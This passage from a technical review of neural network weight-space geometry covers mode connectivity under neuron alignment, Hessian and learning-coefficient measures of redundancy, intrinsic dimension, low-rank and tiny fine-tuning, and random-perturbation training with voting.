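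The vision results are similar. With alignment, the largest vision transformer tested, ViT-L, stays above 69% accuracy on ImageNet along the whole path between the two networks. Without it, accuracy falls to about 0.1%, or chance for a thousand classes. But the two networks themselves score 85.8% and 83.0%, so even with alignment the worst mixture is more than 13 points below the weaker network.

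Perplexity also dips near each end of the language paths. A tenth of the way along the Pythia-6.9B path, it is 9.72, well below that of both original models. Li and Shen tuned the transformations on WikiText, which can't change the models at the ends but can favour mixtures that suit WikiText. This probably explains much of the dip. The reported barrier of 0.18 compares the peak with the ends, so it leaves out the climb from the dip. The loss rises by 0.48 from the lowest point to the highest.

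The mixtures do much worse on other tests. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the original Pythia-1B scores 83.9% and the mixture scores 64.4%. On PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics, the score falls from 71.0% to 56.4%, and guessing would give about 50%. Li and Shen say that a low barrier on WikiText doesn't yet imply that other abilities survive, and suggest that tuning on more text might help.

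The tuning may itself create some of the resemblance. Learned matching uses data to set the free angles in the residual stream, and Pythia-6.9B has more than eight million of them. Weight matching, which uses no data, did not lower the barrier for ViT-L (6.47 before, 6.48 after) or Pythia-410M (4.99 before, 5.65 after). Weight matching may be a poor search method that misses a real correspondence, or learned matching may partly train the path to be good. In either case, the low barriers from learned matching show that loss stays fairly low along the line between well-chosen copies of the two networks, which is a weaker result than showing that the networks were nearly the same to begin with.

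### Removing the symmetries by design

If symmetries cause the barriers, networks without symmetries should connect without alignment. Lim and colleagues tested this with the networks described earlier, in which each neuron has a different set of frozen incoming weights. They trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits, ResNets at 8 times the normal width on CIFAR-10, and networks for graph data. Pairs with frozen weights had lower barriers than ordinary pairs aligned with Git Re-Basin, and sometimes had no barrier.

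This may be weaker support for the conjecture than it appears, because both networks in a pair had the same frozen weights, and these were much larger than the trained ones. In one typical setting, the frozen weights had a standard deviation of 1, against roughly 0.03 for the trained weights. Two networks may connect easily just because they share their largest weights.

A second design avoids part of this problem. It leaves all the ordinary weights free and replaces the activation function with one that multiplies each neuron's total by a number between 0 and 1. That number depends on a fixed random mixture of all the neurons in the layer, so swapping two neurons changes the result. Lim and colleagues prove that this activation function allows neither reordering nor rescaling. Pairs of these networks had lower barriers than ordinary unaligned pairs but higher barriers than pairs aligned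 with Git Re-Basin. Since a barrier remained after the known symmetries were removed, either other symmetries remain or the trained networks are different solutions.

### Solutions from different optimisers

The choice of optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates, can also produce real differences. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (Zhang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares AdamW, the standard optimiser for large networks, with a newer one called Muon. Engineers usually run both with weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. This ends up limiting the size of the largest single weight under AdamW, and how much a weight matrix can stretch any vector under Muon.

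For a ReLU network with only two neurons, there is a dataset on which the AdamW and Muon limits select different perfect solutions. Any continuous path from an AdamW solution to a Muon solution passes through a point where the loss is at least ½. This constructed example depends on the network being narrow. In sufficiently wide two-layer networks, all the perfect solutions form a single connected set.

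The same group trained GPT-2-style models with about 30 million parameters on five text datasets. Even after the group aligned them with Theus and colleagues' method, pairs trained with the same optimiser had average barriers between 0.18 and 0.45 along the straight line connecting them. When the group allowed the path one bend and trained the bend's position, the barriers fell to between 0.01 and 0.06. The group also used a bent path to connect a model trained with AdamW to one trained with Muon, and the loss stayed between 3.48 and 3.55 at the points they measured.

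The bend point is itself a network, and training gave it low loss. A bent path therefore shows that two solutions are connected through a region of low loss, but it is much weaker evidence that they are similar than a straight path would be.

### Connecting wide networks without alignment

Ito and colleagues also challenged the role of reordering. They trained very wide networks and averaged them without alignment, and the averages were nearly as accurate as the originals. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 2.7 percentage points for ResNet-20 at 32 times the normal width and by 1.3 points for VGG-11 at 16 times the normal width. Reordering the neurons by weight matching before averaging increased these drops to 5.1 and 7.0 points, although the results varied a lot between pairs. Even random reordering did little harm.

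The loss barrier came close to zero only after the averaged network's outputs were rescaled, which doesn't change the predicted class. The result also depended on strong weight decay, and with much weaker decay the barriers were large again.

The proposed explanation is that most neurons in these wide networks are almost inactive, and the active neurons in one network are mostly different from those in the other. The averaged network therefore contains both networks side by side at reduced strength, and its output is close to their combined output. This explanation does not depend on the two networks being alike.

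Suppose the networks in the earlier example each have two spare neurons. Network A computes relu(x) − relu(−x) with its first two neurons and leaves the other two at zero, while network B does the same with its last two. Averaging the networks gives incoming and outgoing weights of (½, −½, ½, −½). Each pair of neurons contributes x/4, so the output is x/2. The average of the two-neuron copies was zero, but this one has the right sign for every input, and doubling its output makes it exactly right.

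The two networks here use the same method, but the arithmetic doesn't require it. If the second pair of neurons computed its answer from a different part of the input, the average would still combine the two answers.

### Why a low-loss path doesn't show a shared mechanism

There is evidence that two networks still differ after reordering has aligned them. Kiss and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-20 networks at each of several widths, aligned them in pairs, and looked for the best mixture of each pair rather than the worst. At 16 times the normal width, a mixture of 90% of one network and 10% of its partner was on average 0.18 percentage points more accurate than the first network alone. Moving the first network's weights the same distance in a random direction gave no gain, and neither did the same mixture of unaligned networks. Mixing would have had no effect if alignment had made the two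 networks identical. The gain is small, but it suggests that the partner contributes something the first network lacks.

The loss on the path also depends on the data used to measure it. The earlier network with two weights and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ was trained on the single input (1, 1), with correct output 4. This input could describe images in which every fish is in water, with x₁ recording whether an image contains the shape of a fish and x₂ whether it contains water. A network with weights (4, 0) uses only the shape, and one with weights (0, 4) uses only the water. The weights sum to 4 everywhere on the line between them, so the training loss is zero along it and the networks are linearly mode connected. For a fish on a plate, with input (1, 0), the first network outputs 4 and the second outputs 0.

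This network has no hidden neurons to reorder, so neuron order can't explain the difference between the two solutions. They use different evidence but fit the training data equally well.

In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Lubana and colleagues count two networks as mechanistically similar when their predictions are unaffected by the same changes to the input. The two fish detectors fail this test because removing the water changes the output of only one. Measuring the loss along the line on images of fish out of water would also have revealed a difference: on the input (1, 0), with 4 still the correct output, the loss rises steadily from one end to the other. There would still be no barrier in the middle, because when the output changes linearly along the line, squared error can't rise above the weighted average of its values at the two ends. A test for a shared mechanism therefore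 has to compare the two networks on inputs where the candidate mechanisms disagree.

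## How many directions in weight space matter to a trained network?

Exact symmetries account for only about 1% of GPT-2 small's parameters. If trained networks contain much more redundancy than that, most of it must be approximate, meaning that it comes from weight changes that barely affect the output. Each combination of weight changes is a direction in weight space. In a network with two weights, raising both by the same amount is one direction, and raising the first while lowering the second is another. A network with p parameters has p independent directions, but only some of them substantially affect the trained network's output.

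### Curvature near a minimum

A small step δ away from a minimum raises the loss by about ½δᵀHδ, where the Hessian H is the p × p matrix of the loss's second derivatives. H has p perpendicular eigenvectors, each with an eigenvalue that gives the curvature in that direction. A step of length s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue h raises the loss by about ½hs², so a direction with eigenvalue zero is flat to this approximation.

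If the earlier network, with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, has a single training example with input (1, 1) and correct output 4, its loss can be written as ½(w₁ + w₂ − 4)². All four entries of the Hessian are then 1. The eigenvalue is 2 in the direction that raises both weights equally and 0 in the direction that raises one and lowers the other equally, so only the first of the two directions affects the loss.

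In *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017), Sagun, Evci and colleagues computed the exact Hessian of several small trained networks. Nearly all the eigenvalues were close to zero, and a few were much larger. When they trained networks with between 10 and 70 hidden neurons on the same 1,000 handwritten digits, the large eigenvalues hardly changed, so the extra parameters mostly added eigenvalues near zero. In another experiment, the inputs came from k clusters, one per class, and the networks they plotted had k large eigenvalues. *The Full Spectrum of Deepnet Hessians at Scale* (2018) confirms that full-size image classifiers also have most eigenvalues near zero and a few much larger ones.

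The training data explain part of this pattern. For a network with one output, the Hessian is the sum of two terms. Each training example adds a matrix with a single nonzero eigenvalue to the first term, so with N examples, at least p − N of that term's eigenvalues must be zero. Sagun and colleagues argue that the second term becomes small as training progresses. In the two-weight network, the flat direction existed only because the two inputs never varied separately in the training set. Adding the input (1, 0) changes the eigenvalues from 2 and 0 to about 1.31 and 0.19.

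### Why counting near-zero eigenvalues is unreliable

Computed eigenvalues are rarely exactly zero, so a count needs a cut-off. Sagun and colleagues tried putting it at the largest difference and at the largest ratio between neighbouring eigenvalues. For one tanh network trained on five classes, the difference rule gave 2 large eigenvalues and the ratio rule gave 17. For a ReLU network trained on 20 classes, the counts were 4 and 21.

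Many small eigenvalues can also add up to a large total curvature. A million directions with eigenvalue 0.001 have a total curvature of 1,000, twice that of ten directions with eigenvalue 50. A random step spreads over all the directions, so it would raise the loss more through the million nearly flat ones than through the ten sharp ones. *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density* (2019) argues that in real networks the small eigenvalues hold a non-trivial share of the Hessian's energy.

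Rescaling a ReLU neuron's weights can change the eigenvalues of the loss Hessian without changing the function the network computes. Suppose a neuron with incoming weight a and outgoing weight b must output 6 for the input 1, so that the loss is ½(ab − 6)². At any solution, one eigenvalue is zero and the other is a² + b², which is 13 for the weights (2, 3) and 37 for (1, 6). If a direction counts as important only when its eigenvalue exceeds 20, the network has no important directions at (2, 3) and one at (1, 6).

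Even a Hessian eigenvalue of exactly zero doesn't guarantee a flat direction. The loss w⁴ has a second derivative of zero at w = 0, yet moving w to 0.5 raises the loss by 0.0625. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang et al., 2024) points out that the Hessian's rank (the number of nonzero eigenvalues) doesn't distinguish a direction like this from one that has no effect on the loss.

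### Rebuilding a network from its leading directions

Matveev and colleagues avoid part of the cut-off problem by asking how many directions it takes to get the network's performance back. Their behavioural recovery rank starts from the difference between two networks' outputs on a probe set, measured as described earlier. They adopt that measure from Bushnaq and colleagues (2024). The procedure has four steps:

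1. Compute the Hessian of this difference at the trained weights. Large eigenvalues now mark the directions that change the network's outputs most, whether or not those outputs were correct.
2. Choose a reference point, either all weights at zero or the weights before training, and take the displacement from there to the trained weights.
3. Keep only the part of the displacement that lies along the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues, and add it to the reference point. This gives a rebuilt network.
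4. Find the smallest k for which the rebuilt network performs well enough. The target can be a fixed loss or a fraction of the improvement from the reference point to the trained network.

For example, suppose the network w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ has trained weights (3, 2), and the probe inputs are (1, 0) and (0, 0.1). Its outputs are 3 and 0.2, both correct. The leading direction is along w₁. Starting from zero and keeping only that direction gives weights (3, 0) and outputs 3 and 0, with a mean squared error of 0.02. The recovery rank is therefore 1 if the tolerance is 0.05, and 2 if it is 0.01.

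They tested the recovery rank on a task of known size, using teacher and student networks as Safran and Shamir did. The teacher had 10 inputs, 10 hidden ReLU neurons and 10 outputs, and the students had 3 to 20 hidden neurons. Each extra hidden neuron adds 21 parameters to a student (10 incoming weights, 10 outgoing weights and a bias). While the students were narrower than the teacher, each extra neuron raised the recovery rank by 10.8 directions, about half the number of new parameters. Once the students were as wide as the teacher, each extra neuron raised the rank by only 1.7.

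That analysis assumed the slope changed at the teacher's width. When Matveev and colleagues instead estimated the location of the change from the data, their best estimate was a width of 9.5, with a 90% confidence interval from 8.6 to 11.3. They also varied the numbers of inputs and outputs and added noise to the training answers, and the estimates stayed between 9.4 and 10.9. This is good evidence that, in this setting and at moderate tolerances, the task largely determines how many directions matter.

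At a tight tolerance, when the rebuilt network had to reach a test error of 0.01, the rank instead kept growing with width, well past the teacher's size. Matveev and colleagues suggest that directions with small but nonzero curvature begin to matter at this level, and wider networks have more of them. The rescaling problem also affects this measure, because rescaling a ReLU neuron can change the leading eigenvectors and therefore the rank. When k is small, the rebuilt network may be so far from the trained one that the Hessian no longer describes the outputs well.

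### Why pruning keeps more parameters

The same experiment compared the recovery rank with three kinds of one-shot pruning, which removes parts of a trained network without retraining the rest. One method deletes the smallest weights. Another, Optimal Brain Damage, uses the Hessian to estimate how much each weight matters, and the third deletes whole neurons one at a time. With all three, the number of parameters needed to stay within the tolerance kept growing after the students had passed the teacher's width, so deleting individual weights or neurons didn't reveal the extra redundancy.

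Matveev and colleagues propose that the redundant directions don't line up with individual weights or neurons, since one eigenvector can mix parameters from the whole network. But a check in their appendix suggests a simpler explanation for part of the gap. When they recomputed the best output weights for the remaining neurons after each deletion, the number of parameters kept by neuron pruning also stopped growing with width. The other two methods still kept more parameters in wider students.

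Duplicate neurons show why the correction helps. One neuron in 3·relu(2x) + 2·relu(2x) is redundant, but deleting the second leaves 3·relu(2x), which is too small for every positive x. Raising the remaining outgoing weight to 5 restores the function. Some of the redundancy was therefore in whole neurons, but the pruning method could remove it only if the remaining weights were adjusted to compensate. A low recovery rank also doesn't produce a small file, because each eigenvector has as many entries as the network has parameters.

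### Handwritten digits

The results were less tidy when Matveev and colleagues trained five networks on real data, the MNIST set of handwritten digits. Each network had two hidden layers of equal width, with 32 to 160 neurons per layer and 26,506 to 152,970 parameters in total. The recovery rank stayed a small fraction of the parameter count but rose roughly in proportion to it, with no sign of levelling off. All three pruning methods again kept more parameters than the recovery rank.

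The proposed interpretation is that these networks are still limited by their capacity, so extra width adds directions that matter. This fits poorly with test accuracy, which rose only from 96.7% at width 64 to 96.9% at width 160. The choice of reference point may partly explain the MNIST result, because the networks were rebuilt from their random initial weights, and using initial weights in the teacher-student experiment made the levelling off weaker, though still clear. The evidence is also thin, with one training run per width and accuracy targets of at most 92%, close to what a linear classifier achieves on MNIST.

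### How fast the low-loss volume shrinks

Since any count of directions depends on the error one tolerates, it makes sense to study that dependence directly. This is the approach of singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for statistical models whose parameters the data don't fix uniquely. Draw a small ball around a minimum of the loss, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights inside it whose loss is within ε of the minimum. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt a result of Watanabe's to show that, as ε approaches zero,

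V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ·(−log ε)^(m−1)

where c is a constant. The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. A lower λ means that the volume shrinks more slowly as the tolerance tightens, so the minimum is more degenerate.

Three losses with two weights show how this works. Both weights range from −1 to 1, so the volume is an area.

| Loss | Area within ε of the minimum | At ε = 0.01 | At ε = 0.0001 | λ | m |
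|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 0.031 | 0.00031 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² (w₂ unused) | 4√ε | 0.40 | 0.040 | ½ | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 2√ε·(2 − log ε) | 1.32 | 0.224 | ½ | 2 |

The low-loss region of w₁² + w₂² is a disc of radius √ε. Its area is πε, so λ, the exponent of ε, is 1. Curvature changes only the constant factor in the area. For 100w₁² + w₂², the region is an ellipse with a tenth of the area, and λ is still 1. A loss that is quadratic in all d directions has λ = d/2. When w₂ is unused, the region is a strip of width 2√ε and length 2, so its area is 4√ε and λ falls to ½.

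The loss w₁²w₂² arises in a network with output w₁w₂x when the correct output is always zero. Either weight can take any value as long as the other is zero, so the minima form a cross. The loss is at most ε when |w₁w₂| ≤ s, where s = √ε. In the quarter of the square where both weights are positive, any value of w₂ is allowed if w₁ is less than s, which gives an area of s. If w₁ is larger, w₂ can go up to s/w₁, and integrating over w₁ gives an area of s·log(1/s). The whole square therefore has a low-loss area of 4s + 4s·log(1/s), which equals the formula in the table. The logarithm makes m equal to 2.

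Every entry of the Hessian is zero at the centre of this cross, so counting nonzero eigenvalues would miss both directions, even though moving both weights away from zero raises the loss. λ is ½ there, the same as for a loss with one used weight. Higher-order directions also add to λ, but by less than quadratic ones. A separate w⁴ term adds ¼, while a w² term adds ½. Hoogland and colleagues give the example w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴, for which λ = ½ + ¼ + ¼ = 1.

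Lau and colleagues prove that smooth, invertible changes of coordinates don't change λ. Rescaling a ReLU neuron therefore doesn't affect it, which is an advantage over Hessian eigenvalues and the recovery rank. But because λ describes the limit as ε approaches zero, it can fully count a direction that barely affects the loss. For example, the loss w₁² + 10⁻⁸w₂² has λ = 1, although moving w₂ from 0 to the edge of its range raises the loss by only 10⁻⁸.

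### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure the low-loss volume of a real network directly. Lau and colleagues instead take a random walk around the trained weights. Each step moves the weights downhill on a small batch of data, pulls them back towards the starting point, and adds random noise. This procedure is a form of stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. The estimate is

λ̂ = nβ × (average loss during the walk − loss at the trained weights)

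where n is the number of training examples and β, which Lau and colleagues set to 1/log n, controls how strongly the loss affects the walk. With 50,000 examples, nβ is about 4,621. If the loss during the walk is on average 0.02 higher than at the start, the estimate is about 92, the value for a loss that is quadratic in 184 directions.

This works because the walk stays closer to its start along steeper directions. Along a direction with curvature h, the walk settles to a variance of 1/(nβh), so the average rise in loss is ½h × 1/(nβh) = 1/(2nβ). Multiplying by nβ gives ½ for any curved direction and 0 for a completely flat one.

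The pull towards the starting point makes the estimate undercount directions with low curvature. If the pull has strength γ, a quadratic direction with curvature h adds ½ × nβh/(nβh + γ) to the estimate. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) uses nβ = 30 and γ = 200. With those settings, a direction with curvature 100 adds 0.47, close to the ideal ½, but one with curvature 1 adds only 0.065. A thousand directions with curvature 1 would add 65 instead of 500. The estimator therefore has its own soft cut-off, so a lower estimate can mean that some directions have become less steep, even if the true exponent hasn't changed.

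Lau and colleagues tested the estimator on deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation function. The exact coefficient is known for these networks, and the estimates agreed well with it in networks of up to 100 million parameters. The estimates were also accurate at minima found by ordinary training. This shows that size alone doesn't make the method fail, but deep linear networks are much simpler than the networks people use.

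For ResNet18, an image classifier, there is no exact value to check the estimates against, so Lau and colleagues only compared the estimates with each other. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum all went with lower estimates and better test accuracy, even though most of the runs had reached zero training loss. These results don't show whether the larger low-loss volume that comes with a lower estimate explains the better accuracy.

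### Following a transformer through training

Hoogland and colleagues used the estimator to look for stages in the training of two small transformers. One was a language model with two layers of attention heads and about 3 million parameters. They estimated the coefficient at many points in training, divided the run wherever the smoothed curve was flat, and looked for changes in the model within each stage.

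| Training steps | Main change in the language model |
|---|---|
| 0–900 | Learns which token tends to follow the current one |
| 900–6,500 | Begins to use token positions and learns common longer sequences |
| 6,500–8,500 | Forms heads that attend to the previous token |
| 8,500–17,000 | Forms induction heads |
| After 17,000 | No significant change found |

Induction heads let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text. A head in the first layer marks each token with the token before it. A head in the second layer then finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts the token that followed it. Once "Durs" has been followed by "ley" in a text, the model is much better at predicting "ley" the next time "Durs" appears.

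The other transformer had about 50,000 parameters and learned to infer a linear rule from examples in its input. It first learned to ignore the examples and predict zero, the best constant guess, then learned to use them. Later, the estimated coefficient fell while the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. During this period, many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero, which made the output insensitive to other parameters. Hoogland and colleagues think this explains part of the coefficient's fall.

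In this second model, the trace and largest eigenvalues of the Hessian, measured for comparison with the coefficient, revealed only one of the four stage boundaries. Both measures depend mostly on the steepest directions, so they were unlikely to detect changes in the flat ones.

Training from five random starts gave similar stages in both settings, so the main divisions are not accidents of a single run. But the exact number of stages depends on how much the researchers smooth the curve and how level it must be to mark a boundary. In three of the five language-model runs, the last stage split further. The researchers also looked for changes in the model after drawing the boundaries, and a model in training changes in many ways at once. Changes in the estimate often coincide with changes in what the model does, but as Hoogland and colleagues say, a causal link remains to be established. They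 also say they don't fully understand why the language model's estimate fell between steps 6,500 and 8,500.

There is also a theoretical gap, because the coefficient is defined only at a minimum and a network in the middle of training isn't at one. Sagun and colleagues found small negative eigenvalues even after long training, which mean that the loss goes down in some directions. A random walk from such a point should tend to drift towards lower loss. Hoogland and colleagues got stable estimates by pulling the walk strongly enough towards its starting point, but they leave open what the estimator measures there.

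### Accuracy in large models

The random walk needs careful tuning. If the gradient steps are too large, the estimate diverges, and if they are too small, the walk ends before the estimate settles. If the pull is too weak, the walk escapes to a better solution. Hoogland and colleagues found that settings that work at the end of training can fail earlier. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) had to tune the walk for numerical stability, and its step sizes differ by a factor of 300 between experiments.

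Comparing parts of a network raises the same problem. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (2026) estimates the coefficient separately for attention heads, layers and a full model, using two walks for each estimate. It calibrates the settings on heads at one point in training, then scales them by hand for layers and the full model. The pull is about eight times as strong for the full model as for a head. Since the pull affects how much each direction adds to the estimate, a difference between the estimates for a head and the full model partly reflects the settings.

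Nobody has exact coefficients for large transformers, so the sampling estimates can't be checked directly. *Symmetries and Singularities* (2026) derives exact coefficients for some simpler models and suggests running the sampling estimator on them, but leaves the extension to a full transformer for later work. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the same gap in *Compressibility Measures Complexity*. They check the estimates indirectly and find that, in Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, higher estimates tend to go with less compressible weights. That supports using the estimates to rank models or checkpoints, but it doesn't establish that an estimate of 500, for example, is close to the true coefficient.

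## How small a change to the weights is enough to learn a new task?

The measures above count the directions that matter around a trained network. Another approach is to restrict training to a few directions from the start and find the smallest number with which it still succeeds. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, call this number the intrinsic dimension of the problem.

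### Training in a random subspace

For a network with D parameters, Li and colleagues draw a random starting point θ₀ and a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, and keep both fixed. Gradient descent adjusts only a vector v of d numbers, and the network's parameters are

θ = θ₀ + Pv

Each number in v therefore moves all D parameters at once, in a fixed random direction.

The earlier network whose two weights must sum to 4 needs only one trainable number. If it starts at (1, 0) and the random direction is (0.6, 0.8), the weights are (1 + 0.6v, 0.8v). They sum to 4 when v is about 2.14, which gives weights of about (2.29, 1.71). Any direction works unless it is parallel to the line of solutions. Li and colleagues give a larger example with 1,000 parameters in ten groups, where each group must have a particular sum. This sets ten conditions, so random subspaces begin to contain a solution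 at d = 10. In real networks the solutions form curved sets, which a subspace can miss even when it has enough dimensions.

Real networks rarely match the full network's score exactly, so Li and colleagues count anything that reaches 90% of that score as a solution.

| Task | Network | Parameters | Intrinsic dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Fully connected | 199,210 | 750 |
| MNIST digits | Convolutional | 44,426 | 290 |
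| MNIST, random labels | Fully connected | 959,610 | 190,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Fully connected | 656,810 | 9,000 |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional | 62,006 | 2,900 |
| ImageNet | Convolutional | 1,248,424 | over 500,000 |

The network in the third row needed about 750 dimensions to learn the true labels and 190,000 to memorise 50,000 random labels, or 3.8 dimensions per random label. The measure therefore depends on how much a network has to learn.

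The intrinsic dimension depends much less on the network's size. Across 20 fully connected networks trained on MNIST, the number of parameters varied by a factor of 24, but the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33. Matveev and colleagues, by contrast, found that the recovery rank on MNIST grows with the parameter count. One likely reason for the difference is that the recovery rank counts the directions needed to rebuild one particular trained network, while subspace training can end at any network that scores well enough.

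The 90% target is about as lenient as Matveev and colleagues' accuracy targets on MNIST. When Li and colleagues required the full score, the intrinsic dimension varied widely and sometimes came close to D. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) adds that the measured value depends on the optimiser as well as the tolerance. Random subspaces are a simple choice, but in that paper's experiments pruned networks often reached low loss with fewer parameters, once the remaining weights had been retrained.

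### Starting from a pretrained network

Language models are pretrained to predict words in a very large text collection, then fine-tuned, which means trained further on a particular task. In *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020) applied the subspace method to fine-tuning, using the pretrained weights as θ₀. With 200 trainable numbers, the language model RoBERTa reached 90% of its fully fine-tuned performance on MRPC, a test of whether two sentences mean the same thing. They also found that intrinsic dimension falls during pretraining and tends to be lower in larger models.

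Reaching 90% of full fine-tuning's score is easier than making 90% of its improvement. Suppose full fine-tuning scores 90% on a yes-or-no task where always answering "yes" scores 68%. The target is then 0.9 × 90% = 81%, which requires only 13 of the 22 points that fine-tuning adds.

### Low-rank adaptation

Random subspaces are awkward for large models, because P has as many rows as the model has parameters. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a more practical restriction, low-rank adaptation, which freezes each pretrained matrix W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

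W′ = W + BA

If W has n_out rows and n_in columns, B is n_out × r and A is r × n_in, where the rank r is small. Together they have r(n_in + n_out) trainable numbers. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives 4,096 as an example of a matrix's width and uses a rank of 8. A square matrix of that width has 16,777,216 weights, and its adapter has 8 × 8,192 = 65,536, or 0.39% as many. The adapter's parameters are still partly redundant. As in an attention head's value-output pair, inserting an invertible r × r matrix and its inverse between B and A leaves the product BA exactly unchanged, so 64 of the 65,536 directions have no effect.

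LoRA reduced the number of trainable parameters in the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 by a factor of 10,000. In the original tests on four model families, the adapted models performed as well as fully fine-tuned ones, or better.

### Reasoning with 13 trained parameters

More recent work uses these methods with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own solutions and a checker rewards those with the right final answer. In *Tina*, Wang, Asilis and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way with LoRA. The model was competitive with reasoning models that other groups had trained from the same base by reinforcement learning, and the best version cost $9 to train and evaluate.

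Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went much further. LoRA needs thousands of numbers per matrix even at rank 1. Their method, TinyLoRA, works as follows:

1. Decompose each pretrained matrix W and keep the two directions in which it stretches its input most. These stay fixed.
2. Describe the change to W by a 2 × 2 matrix that recombines those two directions.
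3. Build the 2 × 2 matrix as a weighted sum of fixed random matrices, and train only the weights in the sum.
4. Let many matrices in the model share the same trained weights.

Training 13 numbers brought Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and training 120 brought it to 95%. At 16 bits each, the 13 numbers take up 26 bytes. The size of the improvement depends on the model's starting score, which Morris and colleagues give as 76% in their discussion of this experiment but as 88.2% in a second set of experiments, where training 13 numbers gained only 3.6 points.

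The second set, which covers six maths benchmarks, is more informative. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, full training raised the average from 40.3% to 55.2%, and training just 196 numbers achieved 87% of that gain. For Qwen2.5-7B-Math, full training raised the average from 37.2% to 59.5%, but training 196 numbers achieved only 29% of the gain. Even training 100,352 numbers achieved only four-fifths of it.

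Tiny updates also fell short under supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to reproduce written solutions. Training 13 numbers this way gave 83% accuracy on GSM8K, and training 120 gave 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that supervised training forces a model to absorb every detail of the written solutions, relevant or not. In reinforcement learning, the only useful signal is whether each attempt was right, which is at most one bit per attempt.

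Larger models needed fewer trained numbers, and Llama models needed about ten times as many as Qwen models to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues mention that Qwen's pretraining data may have included similar problems. They also suggest, more broadly, that the model already has the knowledge and only its style has to change, for example to give longer answers. This is plausible because 26 bytes can hold very little mathematics.

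### Good solutions by random guessing

If such small changes are enough, useful ones might be common around the pretrained weights. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, tested this by adding random noise to every weight of a model and scoring the result. They define the solution density as

δ(m) = probability that score(θ + ε) ≥ score(θ) + m

where ε is the noise, with a standard deviation of 0.005 per weight, and m is the required improvement. If 300 of 1,000 noisy copies gain at least five points, the density for five points is 0.3.

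As Qwen2.5 models increased in size from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, the share of perturbed copies that did at least as well as the original rose from 0% to 64% on GSM8K and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, a puzzle in which a model must combine given numbers to reach a target. These shares include copies that only equal the original, so they partly measure how well large models tolerate noise. Gan and Isola also found that copies that did well on one task often did badly on others, especially in larger models. They describe the region of weight space around a large pretrained model as a "thicket" of task experts.

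RandOpt is a training method based on this, and it uses no gradients. In the main experiments, it draws 5,000 noisy copies of the model, scores each on 200 training examples, and keeps the best 50. These 50 then answer each test question by majority vote. With the same amount of training computation, RandOpt mostly matched or beat standard reinforcement learning.

That comparison favoured RandOpt, because the models trained by reinforcement learning usually gave one answer per question and RandOpt gave 50. Gan and Isola report that voting improved the other methods too. They also found that much of the gain was superficial. On GSM8K, RandOpt raised Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's score to 86.7%. Of that gain, 19.0 points came from putting correct answers in the required format and 12.3 points from solving problems the original model had got wrong.

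### The same gains without changing the weights

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, reproduced the gains and then varied which weights received noise. Adding noise to all the weights of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, followed by selection and voting, raised accuracy on Countdown from 66.6% to 90.8%. Adding noise to a single component of the model's first layer achieved at least 85% of that gain.

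They then froze the whole network and added noise only to its output scores. A language model scores every token in its vocabulary and, in these tests, writes the highest-scoring one. Each "copy" was now a set of random biases, one per token, that stayed the same for every step and question. For example, if two tokens score 2.0 and 1.8, biases of −0.3 and +0.1 change the scores to 1.7 and 1.9, and the model writes the second token instead of the first. Selection and voting worked as before.

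The table shows results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. The last row gives the result of a vote over 50 answers sampled from the model in the ordinary way, with no selection.

| Method | Copies tried | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, one answer | none | 63.3% |
| Noise in the weights | 1,000 | 74.7% |
| Noise in the weights | 5,000 | 80.7% |
| Noise in the output scores | 1,000 | 81.3% |
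| Ordinary sampling and voting | none | 77.7% |

Output noise beats weight noise by 6.6 points with 1,000 copies each, but weight noise nearly closes the gap with 5,000. Dufour and colleagues also ran both methods with 5,000 copies on 28 combinations of model and task, using Gan and Isola's original settings. The difference was not statistically significant in 22 combinations, and each method was better in three of the other six. The two methods are therefore about equally good, which is enough to support the objection.

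Voting explains much of the gain. If 51 voters are each right 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Real copies of a model share many errors, so voting helps them less, but no single copy has to be very good at the task. Selection matters more in weaker models. On Countdown with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, voting over ordinary samples reached 24.9%, while selection and voting reached 33.2% with weight noise and 40.4% with output noise.

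Selection can also reward behaviour that has little to do with skill. On a task of classifying chemical reactions, both kinds of noise raised the same model's score from 6.3% to 31.9%, which is exactly the score from always naming the most common class.

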